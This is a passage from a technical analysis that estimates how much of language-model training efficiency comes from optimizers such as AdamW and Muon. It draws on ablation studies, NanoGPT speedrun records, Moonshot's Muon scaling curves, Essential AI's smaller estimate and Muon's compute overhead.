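| Modern against Retro Transformer, fitted lines | 1.33× | 64% |
| Modern against Retro Transformer, training curves | 2.7× | 34% |
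| Modern Transformer against LSTM at a loss of 5.3 | 7.9× | 20% |
| The same, with literature estimates for mixture-of-experts, data and tokenizers | 75.8× | 11% |
| Reconstructed total at 2023 compute | 3,360× | 6% |

These are probably overestimates, because they assume the optimizer's gain multiplies in full. The last row also applies the 1.67× gain from a tiny model to runs with ten million times more compute.

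The 3,360× total is uncertain, but the optimizer's share of it changes little when the total does. Gundlach and colleagues gave the total as 6,930× in the abstract for the 2026 ICML conference and roughly halved it in the latest version. They also varied the gap between the Transformer's and the LSTM's exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total ranged from 485× to 35,860×, while the optimizer's share only went from 8% to 5%. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho objects more broadly that the study extrapolates over about five orders of magnitude, and that the scale-dependence it measures might itself change with scale.

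Adding the optimizer back also raises a historical problem, because the architecture and the optimizer changed at about the same time. Srećković and colleagues point out that language modelling with Transformers relied on Adam from the start, so developers did not save compute by switching Transformers from SGD to Adam. The best LSTMs mostly used plain SGD or RMSProp, an older method that also rescales each weight's update.

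The split of credit for that joint change depends on the assumed order of the steps. Suppose that a Transformer with AdamW is 8× as efficient as an LSTM with SGD, and that Adam does nothing for LSTMs. If the optimizer changes first, it contributes nothing and the Transformer gets credit for the full 8×. If the architecture changes first, the Transformer gets credit for 4.8× and AdamW for the remaining 1.67×, a log share of 25%. Taking logarithms does not remove this problem because the optimizer's value depends on the architecture.

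The study covers no innovations after 2023, so it has no result for Muon, and the only sizeable optimizer gain it measures is from replacing SGD with AdamW.

### The choice of baseline

The Transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with compute, so an optimizer whose gain stays constant accounts for a smaller share of the total efficiency gain at larger budgets. Gundlach and colleagues use the same effect to argue that the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the reference algorithm.

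Suppose a developer trains a new mixture-of-experts Transformer each year with the same algorithm and more compute. Gundlach and colleagues take compute for notable models to grow 4.1× a year. At that rate, the models' efficiency gain over LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, because the gap widens with scale. Their gain over dense Transformers, which use the whole network for every token, stays at 2×, so its growth rate is 0%. The 63% measures a real increase in the compute an LSTM would need to keep up, but the algorithm has not improved.

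An optimizer's share of the progress depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Suppose a new optimizer halves the compute needed at every scale. Measured from dense Transformers, its gain combines with the 2× from mixture-of-experts for a total of 4×, so its log share is 50%. Measured from LSTMs, its gain combines with the 3,360×, so its log share is 8%. The dense Transformer baseline is more useful to a developer deciding what to adopt next, since no large developer is still choosing between Transformers and LSTMs. The LSTM baseline suits an account of the whole period since 2012.

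The 0% may be too low. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites two scaling studies of mixture-of-experts models. One estimates a gain of 7× over dense models at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both the gain grows with compute. If these estimates are right, some progress would appear even against a dense Transformer, and the hypothetical optimizer would account for less than half of the total. With a 7× gain from mixture-of-experts, the optimizer's share would be 26%.

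### How much of the gap is tuning

The 1.67× also depends on how well Gundlach and colleagues tuned SGD. They call hyperparameters a key limitation of their work and found it nearly impossible to scale up an SGD-trained Transformer with a batch size above 128. Even one setting can matter. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and their LSTM's best loss was 6.5 with the dropout settings recommended in earlier work, compared with 5.9 without dropout.

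Srećković and colleagues tuned SGD much more thoroughly. They trained a Transformer with 160 million weights on 1.3 billion tokens and searched over learning rates and momentum values for both SGD and Adam. They reported perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Batch size (sequences) | Adam perplexity | SGD perplexity | Difference in loss | Approximate compute-equivalent gain of Adam |
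|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28.77 | 30.76 | 0.07 | 1.6× |
| 256 | 28.20 | 33.08 | 0.16 | 3× |
| 1,024 | 29.36 | 65.94 | 0.81 | about 110× |

The last column is a rough conversion that assumes the curve Gundlach and colleagues fitted to their own Transformers (exponent 0.093, irreducible loss 1.9) also holds for this larger model and its different training text. The 110× figure in particular could easily be wrong by a large factor. But the pattern is clear, and the value at batch size 64 happens to be close to the 1.67× that Gundlach and colleagues measured at that batch size.

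With even smaller batches, SGD can outperform Adam. Srećković and colleagues found this with a 410-million-weight model at a batch size of 8 and a 1-billion-weight model at a batch size of 16, after tuning the learning rates of both optimizers. By that measure, AdamW's gain over SGD is below 1×.

To find out why SGD does poorly with large batches, one experiment combined the direction of the update from either Adam or SGD with the size of the update from the other. At a batch size of 1,024, Adam's direction with SGD's size worked about as well as Adam, while SGD's direction with Adam's size worked about as badly as SGD. SGD's main problem is therefore the direction of its updates.

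They also offer a theoretical explanation of why batch size matters, based on a simplified relative of Adam that uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every weight by a fixed amount. When the batch is small, the gradient is noisy and the sign is often wrong, so many of the moves cancel out. A larger batch gets the sign right more often, and progress per step grows roughly with the square root of the batch size until nearly all the signs are correct. SGD's average move is proportional to the true gradient whatever the batch size. A larger batch makes the move less noisy but not larger on average, so early in training SGD's progress depends mainly on the number of steps, and a larger batch means fewer steps for a fixed amount of text.

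Developers of large models cannot avoid this problem by using small batches, because they need to split each batch across thousands of chips. The SGD runs that produced the 1.67× figure used 64 sequences of 128 tokens, or about 8,000 tokens per step, while Llama 3 405B used 16 million tokens per step. At that batch size SGD might not reach the target loss at all, which would leave the compute-equivalent gain undefined. So the 1.67× is best read as AdamW's advantage in conditions that suit SGD, and its advantage in a large training run is probably much bigger.

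## What the NanoGPT speedrun records attribute to optimizers

Muon entered language-model training through the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible. Since 2024, contestants have improved one shared training program, and the contest's repository lists the training time after each record. The list covers Muon and dozens of other improvements, so it allows a direct estimate of the optimizer's log share.

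### The rules and the records

Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), entrants use eight Nvidia H100 data-center chips to train a model to a validation loss of 3.28 or lower on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. At that loss, the typical probability of the correct next token is about 4%. Entrants may not change the stream of training and validation tokens or use compiler settings that save a few seconds of training but require very long preparation. They may change nearly everything else, including the architecture, the batch size and the optimizer. Results vary from run to run, so entrants must submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that the average loss meets the target. Models may use about 124 million weights per token, the size of the smallest GPT-2, according to *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026).

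The starting point was llm.c, Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2, which took 45 minutes. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. They cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. The record has fallen further since then. In May 2026 a team of Yale students brought it down from 81.8 to 81.2 seconds, as djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, describes. In June Wang (2026) reported that an AI group called Recursive had cut it from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, about 35 times as fast as the baseline. Later entries may have lowered it again. The shares below use the 31× total, because METR's analysis covers it, and moving to 35× would lower them by less than one percentage point. (A separate track counts training steps instead of minutes, and Prime Intellect, an AI infrastructure company, has had AI agents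 compete on it.)

Contestants typically set a record by lowering the loss, which lets them shorten the run. The Yale team, for example, found that cutting the schedule from 1,440 to 1,410 steps saved 1.64 seconds on their machine but raised the average loss to 3.283, which missed the target. The team then added a small correction to the attention layers, which lowered the loss enough to pass with 1,410 steps. The correction added about 1.1 seconds, so the net saving was 0.55 seconds. A better optimizer also improves the record by lowering the loss, so that fewer steps are needed.

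The times also depend on the machine. The code behind the 81.8-second record took 85.9 seconds on a rented machine with eight of the same chips, a difference of 5%. That is small compared with the speedup from Muon, but many recent records improve on the previous one by less than 5%.

### Four estimates of Muon's share

Muon appeared early in the contest, and three of the first seven records come from introducing or improving it:

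| Record | Date | Time (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 28, 2024 | 45 | llm.c baseline |
| 2 | June 6, 2024 | 31.4 | Tuned learning rate, rotary position encoding |
| 3 | October 4, 2024 | 24.9 | Muon |
| 4 | October 11, 2024 | 22.3 | Improvements to Muon |
| 5 | October 14, 2024 | 15.2 | Several architecture changes |
| 6 | October 18, 2024 | 13.1 | Muon's extra work divided among the chips |
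| 7 | October 18, 2024 | 12.0 | Newer version of PyTorch |

The simplest estimate counts only record 3, which cut training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. This 1.26× speedup accounts for 7% of the 31× total on a log scale. Record 4, set a week later, completed the changes needed to make Muon work well. Counting both records gives a 1.41× speedup and a 10% share.

Record 6 arguably counts as a gain from Muon too. The eight chips had not been sharing the orthogonalization efficiently, and dividing it among them cut 2.1 minutes from a 15.2-minute run. *Dion* warns about this kind of repeated work in large distributed runs. Record 3's time includes this overhead, which contestants removed two weeks later, so record 3 understates Muon's value. Multiplying the gains from records 3, 4 and 6 gives 1.63×, or 14% of the total.

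Another approach is to compare the two optimizers directly. Jordan estimates that Muon is about 1.5× more sample-efficient in this contest, with under 2% extra time. That is a net speedup of about 1.47×, or 11% of the 31× total on a log scale.

| Measurement | Gain | Log share of the 31× total |
|---|---|---|
| Record 3 | 1.26× | 7% |
| Records 3 and 4 | 1.41× | 10% |
| Jordan's claim of about 1.5× fewer tokens and under 2% extra time | 1.47× | 11% |
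| Records 3, 4 and 6 | 1.63× | 14% |

The highest estimate is about twice the lowest, and none of these measurements completely isolates the optimizer's effect. Record 3 is the only one of the first 21 records without a public log, so outsiders cannot easily check whether it changed anything besides the optimizer. It came four months after record 2, which left plenty of time for other changes. Record 4 has a public log, but the short description of "Muon improvements" does not separate changes to the update rule from faster code or better settings.

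Jordan's figure is for the optimizer alone, but the repository gives it only as a round number. It also depends on how carefully he tuned Adam for the comparison. If better tuning had cut the tokens Adam needed by 10%, Muon's gain would fall to 1.32× and its share to 8%.

The gain credited to Muon depends on the baseline. Record 2 used AdamW and saved more time than record 3 did, through a better learning rate and position encoding. Comparing record 3 directly with the original llm.c baseline would credit Muon with a gain of 1.81× and a share of 17%, although much of that came from record 2. Outside the official records, flukeskywalker's *modded-nanoGPT-remixed* recombines techniques from the contest to get stronger plain baselines.

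### Why the order changes the share

As with the joint move to Transformers and Adam, the credit Muon gets depends on the order in which changes were made. Contestants added Muon when the program still resembled GPT-2, then tested each new idea with Muon and kept it only if it helped. Some of those ideas might help less with Adam, and ideas that would have worked better with Adam never entered the program. Removing Muon from the finished program would therefore probably slow training by more than adding it to the earlier one sped training up.

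Muon's share of the 31× total speedup depends on whether it is counted at record 3 or last, and neither order is more correct. Suppose that the March 2026 program took twice as long to train with AdamW as with Muon. Counting Muon last would then give it 2×, or 20% of the total on a log scale, and leave about 16× for the remaining changes. Counting it at record 3 gives it 1.26×, or 7%, and leaves 25×.

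Muon's share of the total speedup also depends on the last record counted. At record 4, the total speedup was 2.0×, and Muon's two records made up 49% of it on a log scale. By January 2025 the total was 15× and their share was 13%. It is now 10%, because contestants kept finding other improvements.

### Later optimizer records

Most of the optimizer work after October 2024 refined Muon or made it run faster. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) describes 16 changes from July to October 2025, when the record fell from about 3 minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds. Only one changes Muon's mathematics, replacing the Newton–Schulz iteration with Polar Express, a more accurate way to orthogonalize the update.

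Three others speed up the same calculation:

- Contestants reshaped the weight matrices to equal sizes, so that the chips could exchange gradients without padding.
- They processed several matrices at once.
- They wrote special code for multiplying a matrix by its own transpose, which is the first operation in Newton–Schulz. The result is symmetric, so the chip needs to compute only half of it.

The 16 changes combined gave a speedup of about 1.29×, or 7% of the 31× total on a log scale. The four changes to Muon can account for only part of that, so this period adds less to the optimizer's share than record 3 did.

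A later record used NorMuon, a variant of Muon that borrows an idea from Adam. The contributor varunneal explains that NorMuon orthogonalizes the update, then divides each row by a running estimate of its usual size. Adam makes a similar correction for each weight separately. The record also used a newly tuned learning rate, so its time does not isolate the optimizer's effect.

The method's own paper, *NorMuon*, reports 21.74% better training efficiency than Adam and 11.31% better than Muon on a model with 1.1 billion weights. These figures imply that plain Muon beat Adam by only about 9%, or 13% if the percentages refer to savings in tokens. Both estimates are far below the 1.26× to 1.63× from the speedrun, which suggests that Muon's advantage depends heavily on the model and on how researchers set up the comparison.

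### Sorting all the records

METR and Gundlach both tried to explain the whole speedup by sorting the records into categories with help from a language model. In April 2026, a METR researcher went through the code changes with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, and graded each record by how non-obvious the idea was and where it came from.

| Type of record | Combined speedup | Log share |
|---|---|---|
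| Shallow or moderate idea | 21× | 88% |
| Deep idea or breakthrough | about 1.5× | 12% |
| Imported from a paper or library | 6.7× | 55% |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0× | 32% |
| Invented in the speedrun | 1.6× | 14% |

The top two rows and the bottom three divide the same 31× in two different ways. METR calls an idea shallow if it amounts to adjusting a setting or using an existing library. Record 12, for example, mostly consisted of switching to a newly released PyTorch feature for attention. It cut the time from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes, a larger gain (1.43×) than that of record 3 (1.26×), which METR classes as a breakthrough.

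Muon accounts for much of the gain in the small categories that contain it. On a log scale, its 1.26× gain from record 3 is more than half of the combined gain from deep ideas and breakthroughs, and about half of the gain from inventions. It was the only invention among the first 20 records. Roughly 19 of the later records, about a third, were inventions, but together they added only about 1.27×.

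METR's labeling of Muon as "invented" is debatable. Jordan says that much of Muon's design came from experiments in an earlier image recognition contest. The idea of using a Newton–Schulz iteration came from a draft by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, who built on an older optimizer called Shampoo. If METR had called Muon an adaptation, the speedup from inventions would shrink from 1.6× to about 1.27×, but the optimizer's share would not change.

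Gundlach, the first author of the earlier ablation study, asked Claude to assign each record a single category, such as "architecture" or "optimizer", and then spot-checked the results. In this classification, architecture was the largest source of progress. That category includes most changes to the model itself, such as activation functions and skip connections, which carry information past one or more layers. He calls the sorting inherently subjective and notes that some records made advances in several categories.

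The single-category rule matters a lot for optimizers because Claude had to assign a record's whole gain to one category even when the record combined several changes. Record 9 combined new skip connections with a gradual increase in momentum and a limit on the model's raw outputs. Record 11 combined skip connections with a doubled learning rate.

The first 21 records cut the training time from 45 to 2.93 minutes, a 15× speedup. In the repository's descriptions, only records 3, 4 and 6 list optimizer changes alone, and together they account for 18% of the speedup on a log scale. Five other records mention the optimizer, the learning rate or the momentum along with other changes, and counting these in full gives an upper bound of 49%. The true figure is probably much closer to 18%, since most of record 9's gain and a large part of record 2's likely came from the architecture. But a program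 that sorts the records by keyword could produce very different charts depending on whether it gives priority to "optimizer" or "architecture".

METR also looked at which part of the training system each record changed. Early records mostly changed the architecture, and middle ones more often changed attention and how work is split between chips. Optimizer and low-level code improvements became more common later, when each record saved much less time.

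### Hours, FLOP and the yearly rate

To find out how much of the speedup came from using less training compute, Gundlach asked Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to estimate the tokens and FLOP used for each record. He found that the FLOP count fell almost as fast as the training time. Everything else, such as faster code and better use of the chips, contributed about 1.1× from 2024 to 2026, or 3% of the total speedup on a log scale.

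According to Jordan's figures, by early 2025 contestants had cut the number of training tokens from 10 billion to 0.73 billion, a factor of 13.7, while training time fell by a factor of 15. Most of the speedup therefore came from learning more from each token, although this rough comparison ignores changes in the FLOP needed per token.

The 1.1× looks a little low, because records 7 and 10 together gave 1.15× and neither seems to reduce the number of operations much. Record 7 switched to a newer version of PyTorch, and record 10 switched to a less precise number format. Some other records may have slowed the hardware down, for instance by adding operations that the chips perform less efficiently, or the AI tools' FLOP estimates may be slightly wrong.

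Gundlach thinks the baseline partly explains the small figure, because llm.c already used well-optimized software in 2024. For the earlier period, he compared the cost of originally training the largest GPT-2 in 2019, roughly $43,000 to $50,000, with the $672 cost of Karpathy's 2024 replication. Hardware had become about ten times cheaper per operation, and the replication used about a third of the FLOP. The remaining cost reduction, a factor of a little over 2, would come from better use of the hardware. The inputs are rough, so the real factor could be negligible or fairly large.

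Gundlach spreads the speedrun's gain over the seven years from GPT-2's release in 2019 to 2026 and calculates that FLOP efficiency improved by 1.61× a year. Over the contest's own 22 months, the speedup was between six and seven times a year. The longer period is better for measuring the field's progress because contestants used many techniques that other researchers had developed since 2019. At 1.61× a year, the 1.63× gain from Muon's three records equals about a year of progress, and the 1.26× gain from record 3 alone equals about six months.

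The speedrun rate of 1.61× a year is close to the 1.58× a year that Gundlach and colleagues' ablation study implies for models trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach calls the match suspiciously close. The two methods agree less over the years they both cover, 2019 to 2023, for which the speedrun rate implies a 6.77× gain and the ablation study found 2.85×. Gundlach suspects that some speedrun techniques do not work for larger models, that contestants have over-optimized for the contest, and that the ablation study missed some innovations.

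### Fixed training text

The contest rules keep the data fixed, so the records cannot include gains from better training text. In January 2025, a run reached the target in 2.77 minutes, when the official record was 2.99, by using a tokenizer with a vocabulary almost half the size. Jordan called the run very interesting but did not count it because it changed the tokens.

Gundlach estimates that counting better data, and better use of it, raises the total gain since GPT-2 from about 30× to about 300×. He bases this on Karpathy's replications, which matched GPT-2's scores on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, with three to ten times fewer tokens. But GPT-2's developers trained on the same text many times, and probably used too little of it for the model's size. He therefore thinks text quality explains only 2× to 4× of the gain, and warns that the 300× figure is hard to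 interpret.

Muon accounts for a smaller share of the total when the total includes gains from better data and hardware use. METR cites two estimates of the full gain since 2019. Gundlach estimates a 75× reduction in cost, and Whitfill estimates a 707× reduction in training time on fixed hardware.

| Total | Share of a 1.26× gain | Share of a 1.63× gain |
|---|---|---|
| 15×: speedrun, January 2025 | 8% | 18% |
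| 31×: speedrun, March 2026 | 7% | 14% |
| 75×: Gundlach's cost reduction since 2019 | 5% | 11% |
| 300×: speedrun gain plus better data and use of data | 4% | 9% |
| 707×: Whitfill's reduction in time since 2019 | 4% | 7% |

These totals measure different things. The last includes gains from running the same operations faster, which a forecaster should exclude when comparing the optimizer with other savings in training compute.

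### Failed ideas and very short runs

Contestants submit only what works, so the records include Muon but not the many optimizers that did not help. This might make optimizer research look more productive than it is. But the contest also rejects some optimizers for reasons that would not apply to a long training run.

The Yale team tried four alternatives, AdaMuon, AdEMAMix, schedule-free Adam and Dion, and none helped. djdumpling's explanation is that the run, now under 1,500 steps, is too short. All four optimizers keep slowly changing averages that take longer than that to become useful. AdEMAMix, for example, averages over tens of thousands of steps. Djdumpling suggests that some of these optimizers might still set a record on the contest's longer track for a medium-sized model.

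Another bias against new optimizers is that they have to outperform the existing one, which experts have tuned for months. The team's successful change was an addition to the program, so it only had to be better than leaving it out. Muon had an easier start because it replaced AdamW at record 3, when contestants had only begun to tune the program. The near absence of new optimizers in recent records is therefore only weak evidence that better ones do not exist.

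### Gains that may not carry over to larger models

The speedrun model is tiny, and some of its improvements work only at that size. Jordan accepts that limits on the model's raw outputs, and other techniques that impose extra structure on the network, will probably not work on larger models. Gundlach distinguishes these scale-specific improvements from gains that grow steadily with compute. A learning-rate adjustment that suits a 90-second run may not help in a run that lasts months.

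The speedrun recipe has also been tested on larger models. In October 2024 Jordan scaled it up to 1.5 billion weights and matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's baseline. This is a 2.5× saving, while the small model had gained 3.4× over its own baseline by then. Trendshift's *Modded-NanoGPT*, a later copy of the repository page, lists a test on a model with 350 million weights and a target loss of 2.92. Scaling up the small model's recipe cut the time from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes, or 11.9×, when the small model's gain was 15×. Most of the gain carried over in both tests, but each changed the whole recipe at once, so we can't tell from them how much Muon contributed. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that many of the recent improvements in his nanochat project also came from the speedrun.

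METR and Gundlach differ on whether Muon's gains grow with scale. METR gives Muon as an example of a speedrun innovation whose benefits grow with scale and could therefore transfer to frontier models, noting that the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 use it. Their use of Muon shows that it works at that size, but not that the gain is larger there. Gundlach sees no clear case of strong scale dependence among the speedrun's algorithms, and finds slightly larger gains for small models.

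The optimizer's share at large scale depends on how much of Muon's gain and of the other improvements survives. If half of the other gains, on a log scale, disappeared in a large model while Muon kept its 1.63× gain, the total would fall to about 7× and Muon's share would rise from 14% to 25%. If Muon's gain also shrank, to the roughly 9% that the *NorMuon* figures imply at 1.1 billion weights, its share would be 6%.

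## Developers' evidence that Muon halves training compute

The claim that Muon halves training compute comes from Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers of five sizes and fitted a curve to each optimizer's losses. They estimated that Muon needs about 52% of AdamW's FLOP to reach the same loss, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.9×. The largest of these models has 1.5 billion weights, twelve times as many as the speedrun model.

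The developers had to change Muon first. When they trained an 800-million-weight model on 100 billion tokens, about five times the ideal amount for its size, the original Muon took an early lead that faded as some weights grew too large. Adding AdamW's weight decay solved this. The size of Muon's updates also depends on the shape of the matrix. If the longer side is four times as long, each weight moves half as far. They multiplied the update by the square root of the longer side to cancel this, and then by 0.2 to match the typical size of an AdamW update.

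### How the 52% follows from the fitted curves

| Weights | Training tokens | Batch size (tokens) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 399 million | 8.9 billion | 0.8 million | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| 545 million | 14.0 billion | 1.0 million | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| 822 million | 20.8 billion | 1.3 million | 1.0 × 10²⁰ |
| 1.1 billion | 28.5 billion | 1.6 million | 1.9 × 10²⁰ |
| 1.5 billion | 38.9 billion | 2.1 million | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |

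The last column uses the approximation of six FLOP per weight per token. The curves that Liu and colleagues fitted are:

$$L_{\text{Muon}} = 2.506\, C^{-0.052}, \qquad L_{\text{AdamW}} = 2.608\, C^{-0.054}$$

*C* is the training compute in PFLOP/s-days, a unit equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At one unit, AdamW's loss is 2.608 and Muon's is 2.506, a difference of about 4%. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives

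$$\frac{C_{\text{Muon}}}{C_{\text{AdamW}}} \approx 0.46\, C_{\text{AdamW}}^{\,0.038}$$

The ratio is 44% for the smallest model and 49% for the largest. The published figure of 52% is slightly less favorable to Muon. The graph in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* has the label 0.519×, a ratio that these equations give at about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, four to five times the compute of the largest model. Liu and colleagues cite the graph for the 52% and show no calculation, so it is unclear which point on the curves they used.

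The exponents are so small that a 4% difference in loss corresponds to a twofold difference in compute. A 1% difference corresponds to about 1.2×, so even a small flaw in either set of runs would noticeably change the result.

AdamW's exponent is slightly larger, so the curves move closer together as compute grows. Taken literally, the equations imply that Muon's gain falls from about 2.0× for the largest test model to 1.6× at 10²³ FLOP and 1.4× at 10²⁵ FLOP. But Liu and colleagues give the exponents to only three decimal places, and with rounding alone, the gain at 10²⁵ FLOP could be anywhere from 1.1× to 1.7×. The test models also span only a 16-fold range of compute, which is too little to tell whether the gain shrinks with scale.

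### The AdamW baseline

Liu and colleagues tuned AdamW at several compute budgets. For each budget, they varied the number of weights and the number of tokens while keeping their product fixed, and chose the combination with the lowest loss. They then searched over learning rates and batch sizes, and repeated the whole procedure two or three times. They used the best AdamW settings for Muon too, which probably favors AdamW because Muon's own best settings may be different.

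The team did some tuning of Muon, trying five update sizes from 0.05 to 0.8 and finding that 0.2 and 0.4 worked much better than the rest. They also tested two ways of correcting for a matrix's shape against a baseline with no correction. But their list of searched AdamW settings does not include weight decay or the two averaging rates in AdamW's formula. If better values for these had cut AdamW's loss by 1%, Muon's gain would be about 1.6× instead of 1.9×. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the training text is proprietary, and some independent comparisons with carefully tuned AdamW have found smaller gains.

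Under the recipe that Liu and colleagues derived, a developer with 52% of the compute would train a model with about 28% fewer weights on about 27% fewer tokens, so the 52% figure does not mean that Muon needs 48% fewer tokens.

### Moonlight and its AdamW twin

Liu and colleagues also used Muon to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion weights, about 3 billion of which are active for each token. Training it on 5.7 trillion tokens took about 8 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 200 times the compute of the largest model in the scaling experiments. To isolate the optimizer's effect, they trained a second model, Moonlight-A, with AdamW and otherwise the same settings, and compared the two after 1.2 trillion tokens.

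| Benchmark | AdamW (Moonlight-A) | Muon (Moonlight) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 60.2 | 60.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 45.3 | 43.2 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 29.3 | 37.2 |
| MBPP (coding) | 49.2 | 52.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 43.8 | 45.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 16.1 | 19.8 |

Muon did better on 10 of the 11 benchmarks in the full comparison, with the largest gains in coding and mathematics. This is good evidence that Muon still helps at 1.6 × 10²² FLOP. But the comparison does not show how much compute Muon saves, because nobody trained Moonlight-A for longer to see when it would catch up. Both models were also tested partway through training, before the learning rate had fallen to its final value.

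The finished Moonlight also scored far higher than public models of similar size. It scored 70.0 on MMLU, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite, trained using AdamW with the same number of active weights and tokens, scored 58.3. Most of that gap probably didn't come from the optimizer. DeepSeek's V3-Small is the same size as Moonlight-A and also used AdamW, with slightly more tokens, yet it scored 53.3 on MMLU against Moonlight-A's 60.2. Moonshot's data and other choices therefore added about 7 points there, and switching to Muon added 0.2.

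Liu and colleagues found that Muon's advantage also depends on the optimizer used after pretraining, the main training run on large amounts of text. They fine-tuned both models on example conversations with each optimizer. Using Muon in both stages gave the best scores. The model pretrained with Muon and fine-tuned with AdamW scored 50.2 on MMLU, below the 52.0 of the model trained with AdamW throughout. The saving therefore applies to pretraining, and a developer who keeps AdamW for fine-tuning could lose some of it.

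### Essential AI's smaller saving

In *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining*, Essential AI estimates that Muon needs 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW to reach the same loss, a 1.11× to 1.18× gain in token efficiency. The team trained models with 100 million to 4 billion weights on web text and Python code. It searched for settings most thoroughly at 100 million weights, checked them at 500 million, ran a smaller search at 1 billion and applied the results to the larger models.

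Essential AI's figure implies a much smaller share of progress for the optimizer than Moonshot's 1.9× does. If the compute needed for a given loss falls threefold a year, Moonshot's figure equals about seven months of progress, and Essential AI's equals one to two months.

Part of the difference may come from how the two teams measured the saving. Each point on Moonshot's curves is a completed run with its own learning-rate schedule. Essential AI counted the tokens each optimizer used to reach several target losses, and apparently took many of these counts partway through a run. The learning rate affects how fast loss falls at that point, so the same difference in loss can correspond to different numbers of tokens. Moonshot also let the model size change, but this explains little, because under the Chinchilla law a Muon model the same size as the AdamW one would still need only slightly more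 than half the tokens. The two teams also used different text and model designs, so the cause remains uncertain.

### Batch size and training time

Essential AI found that Muon's data advantage (AdamW's tokens divided by Muon's) stays constant or grows as batches get larger. Once batches are so large that doubling them no longer halves the number of steps, both optimizers need more tokens, and the advantage grows if AdamW's requirement rises by a larger percentage. For example, if AdamW needs 22 billion tokens and Muon 20 billion with small batches, the ratio is 1.1. If larger batches raise those numbers to 33 billion and 27 billion, the ratio becomes 1.2, even though Muon also needs more tokens than before.

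Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) offer a possible reason in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*. They hypothesize that gradients in very large batches contain less noise, which disrupts the running average of squared gradients that AdamW divides by. Muon does not use such an average.

Large batches let developers spread a run over more chips and finish sooner. Essential AI tested this with its 500-million-weight models, using 8 chips for the smallest batches and 128 for the largest, and measured how long each optimizer took to reach a target loss. Muon reached it sooner with the same number of chips and needed fewer chips to meet the same deadline. A developer might therefore choose Muon to save time even if it saved little compute.

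Batch size matters even more for mixture-of-experts models. Khona and colleagues note that if each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, each expert trains on only about 3% of the batch. With a batch of 25 million tokens, each expert trains on about 0.8 million, while the shared layers have to train on all 25 million.

### A second report of 48–52%

Mehta, Dandekar and colleagues (2025) report in *Muon* that Muon reached target losses with 48–52% of AdamW's FLOP on models with 17 million to 203 million weights. These figures are close to Moonshot's but only weakly support them. The paper also repeats Essential AI's finding of 10–15% fewer tokens as if it agreed with these figures, but on a model of fixed size, 15% fewer tokens would save only about 15% of the FLOP.

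One of the study's own tests also raises doubts about its baseline. On a 54-million-weight model, AdamW took 33,000 steps to reach the target and Muon took 17,000. A version of Muon without orthogonalization, which left only the momentum, took 22,000. So about 61% of the gain, on a log scale, remained without the step that defines Muon. Plain momentum usually does worse than Adam on Transformers, except with very small batches, as Srećković and colleagues found. The most likely explanation is that AdamW was poorly tuned, and Mehta and colleagues describe no separate search for its settings.

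### What Muon itself costs

Each round of the Newton–Schulz iteration needs three matrix multiplications, and most developers use five rounds per training step. For a square matrix with side *m*, each multiplication takes about 2*m*³ FLOP, so five rounds take 30*m*³. Training the same matrix on a batch of *B* tokens takes about 6*m*²*B*. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\text{overhead} \approx \frac{5m}{B}$$

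For Llama 3 405B, with *m* at 16,384 and *B* at 16 million, this gives the theoretical overhead of 0.5%. A mixture-of-experts model has a higher overhead at the same batch size, because Muon orthogonalizes every expert's matrices at each step even though each expert has processed only a small part of the batch.

The overhead also depends on how developers divide the work among chips. AdamW updates each weight separately, so chips can split its work in any way, but Muon needs the whole matrix. In Moonshot's version, each chip gathers the full matrix, orthogonalizes it and discards the parts it does not need. According to *Dion*, Meta's setup for Llama 3 405B used 8-way and 128-way splits, which together spread each matrix over 1,024 chips. If all of them repeated the full calculation, the 0.5% would grow to about 500%. At Moonshot's smaller scale, Liu and colleagues saw no noticeable slowdown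 compared with AdamW. They put the optimizer's usual share of step time at 1–3% and calculated that Muon sends at most 25% more data between chips. Muon also stores one running average, while AdamW stores two.

NVIDIA avoids most of the repetition by assigning whole layers to different chips. It measured the speed of two models on its GB300 chips:

| Model | AdamW (TFLOP/s per chip) | Muon, total | Muon, model's share | Muon, optimizer's share |
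|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1,051 | 1,080 | 1,029 | 51 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 713 | 721 | 686 | 35 |

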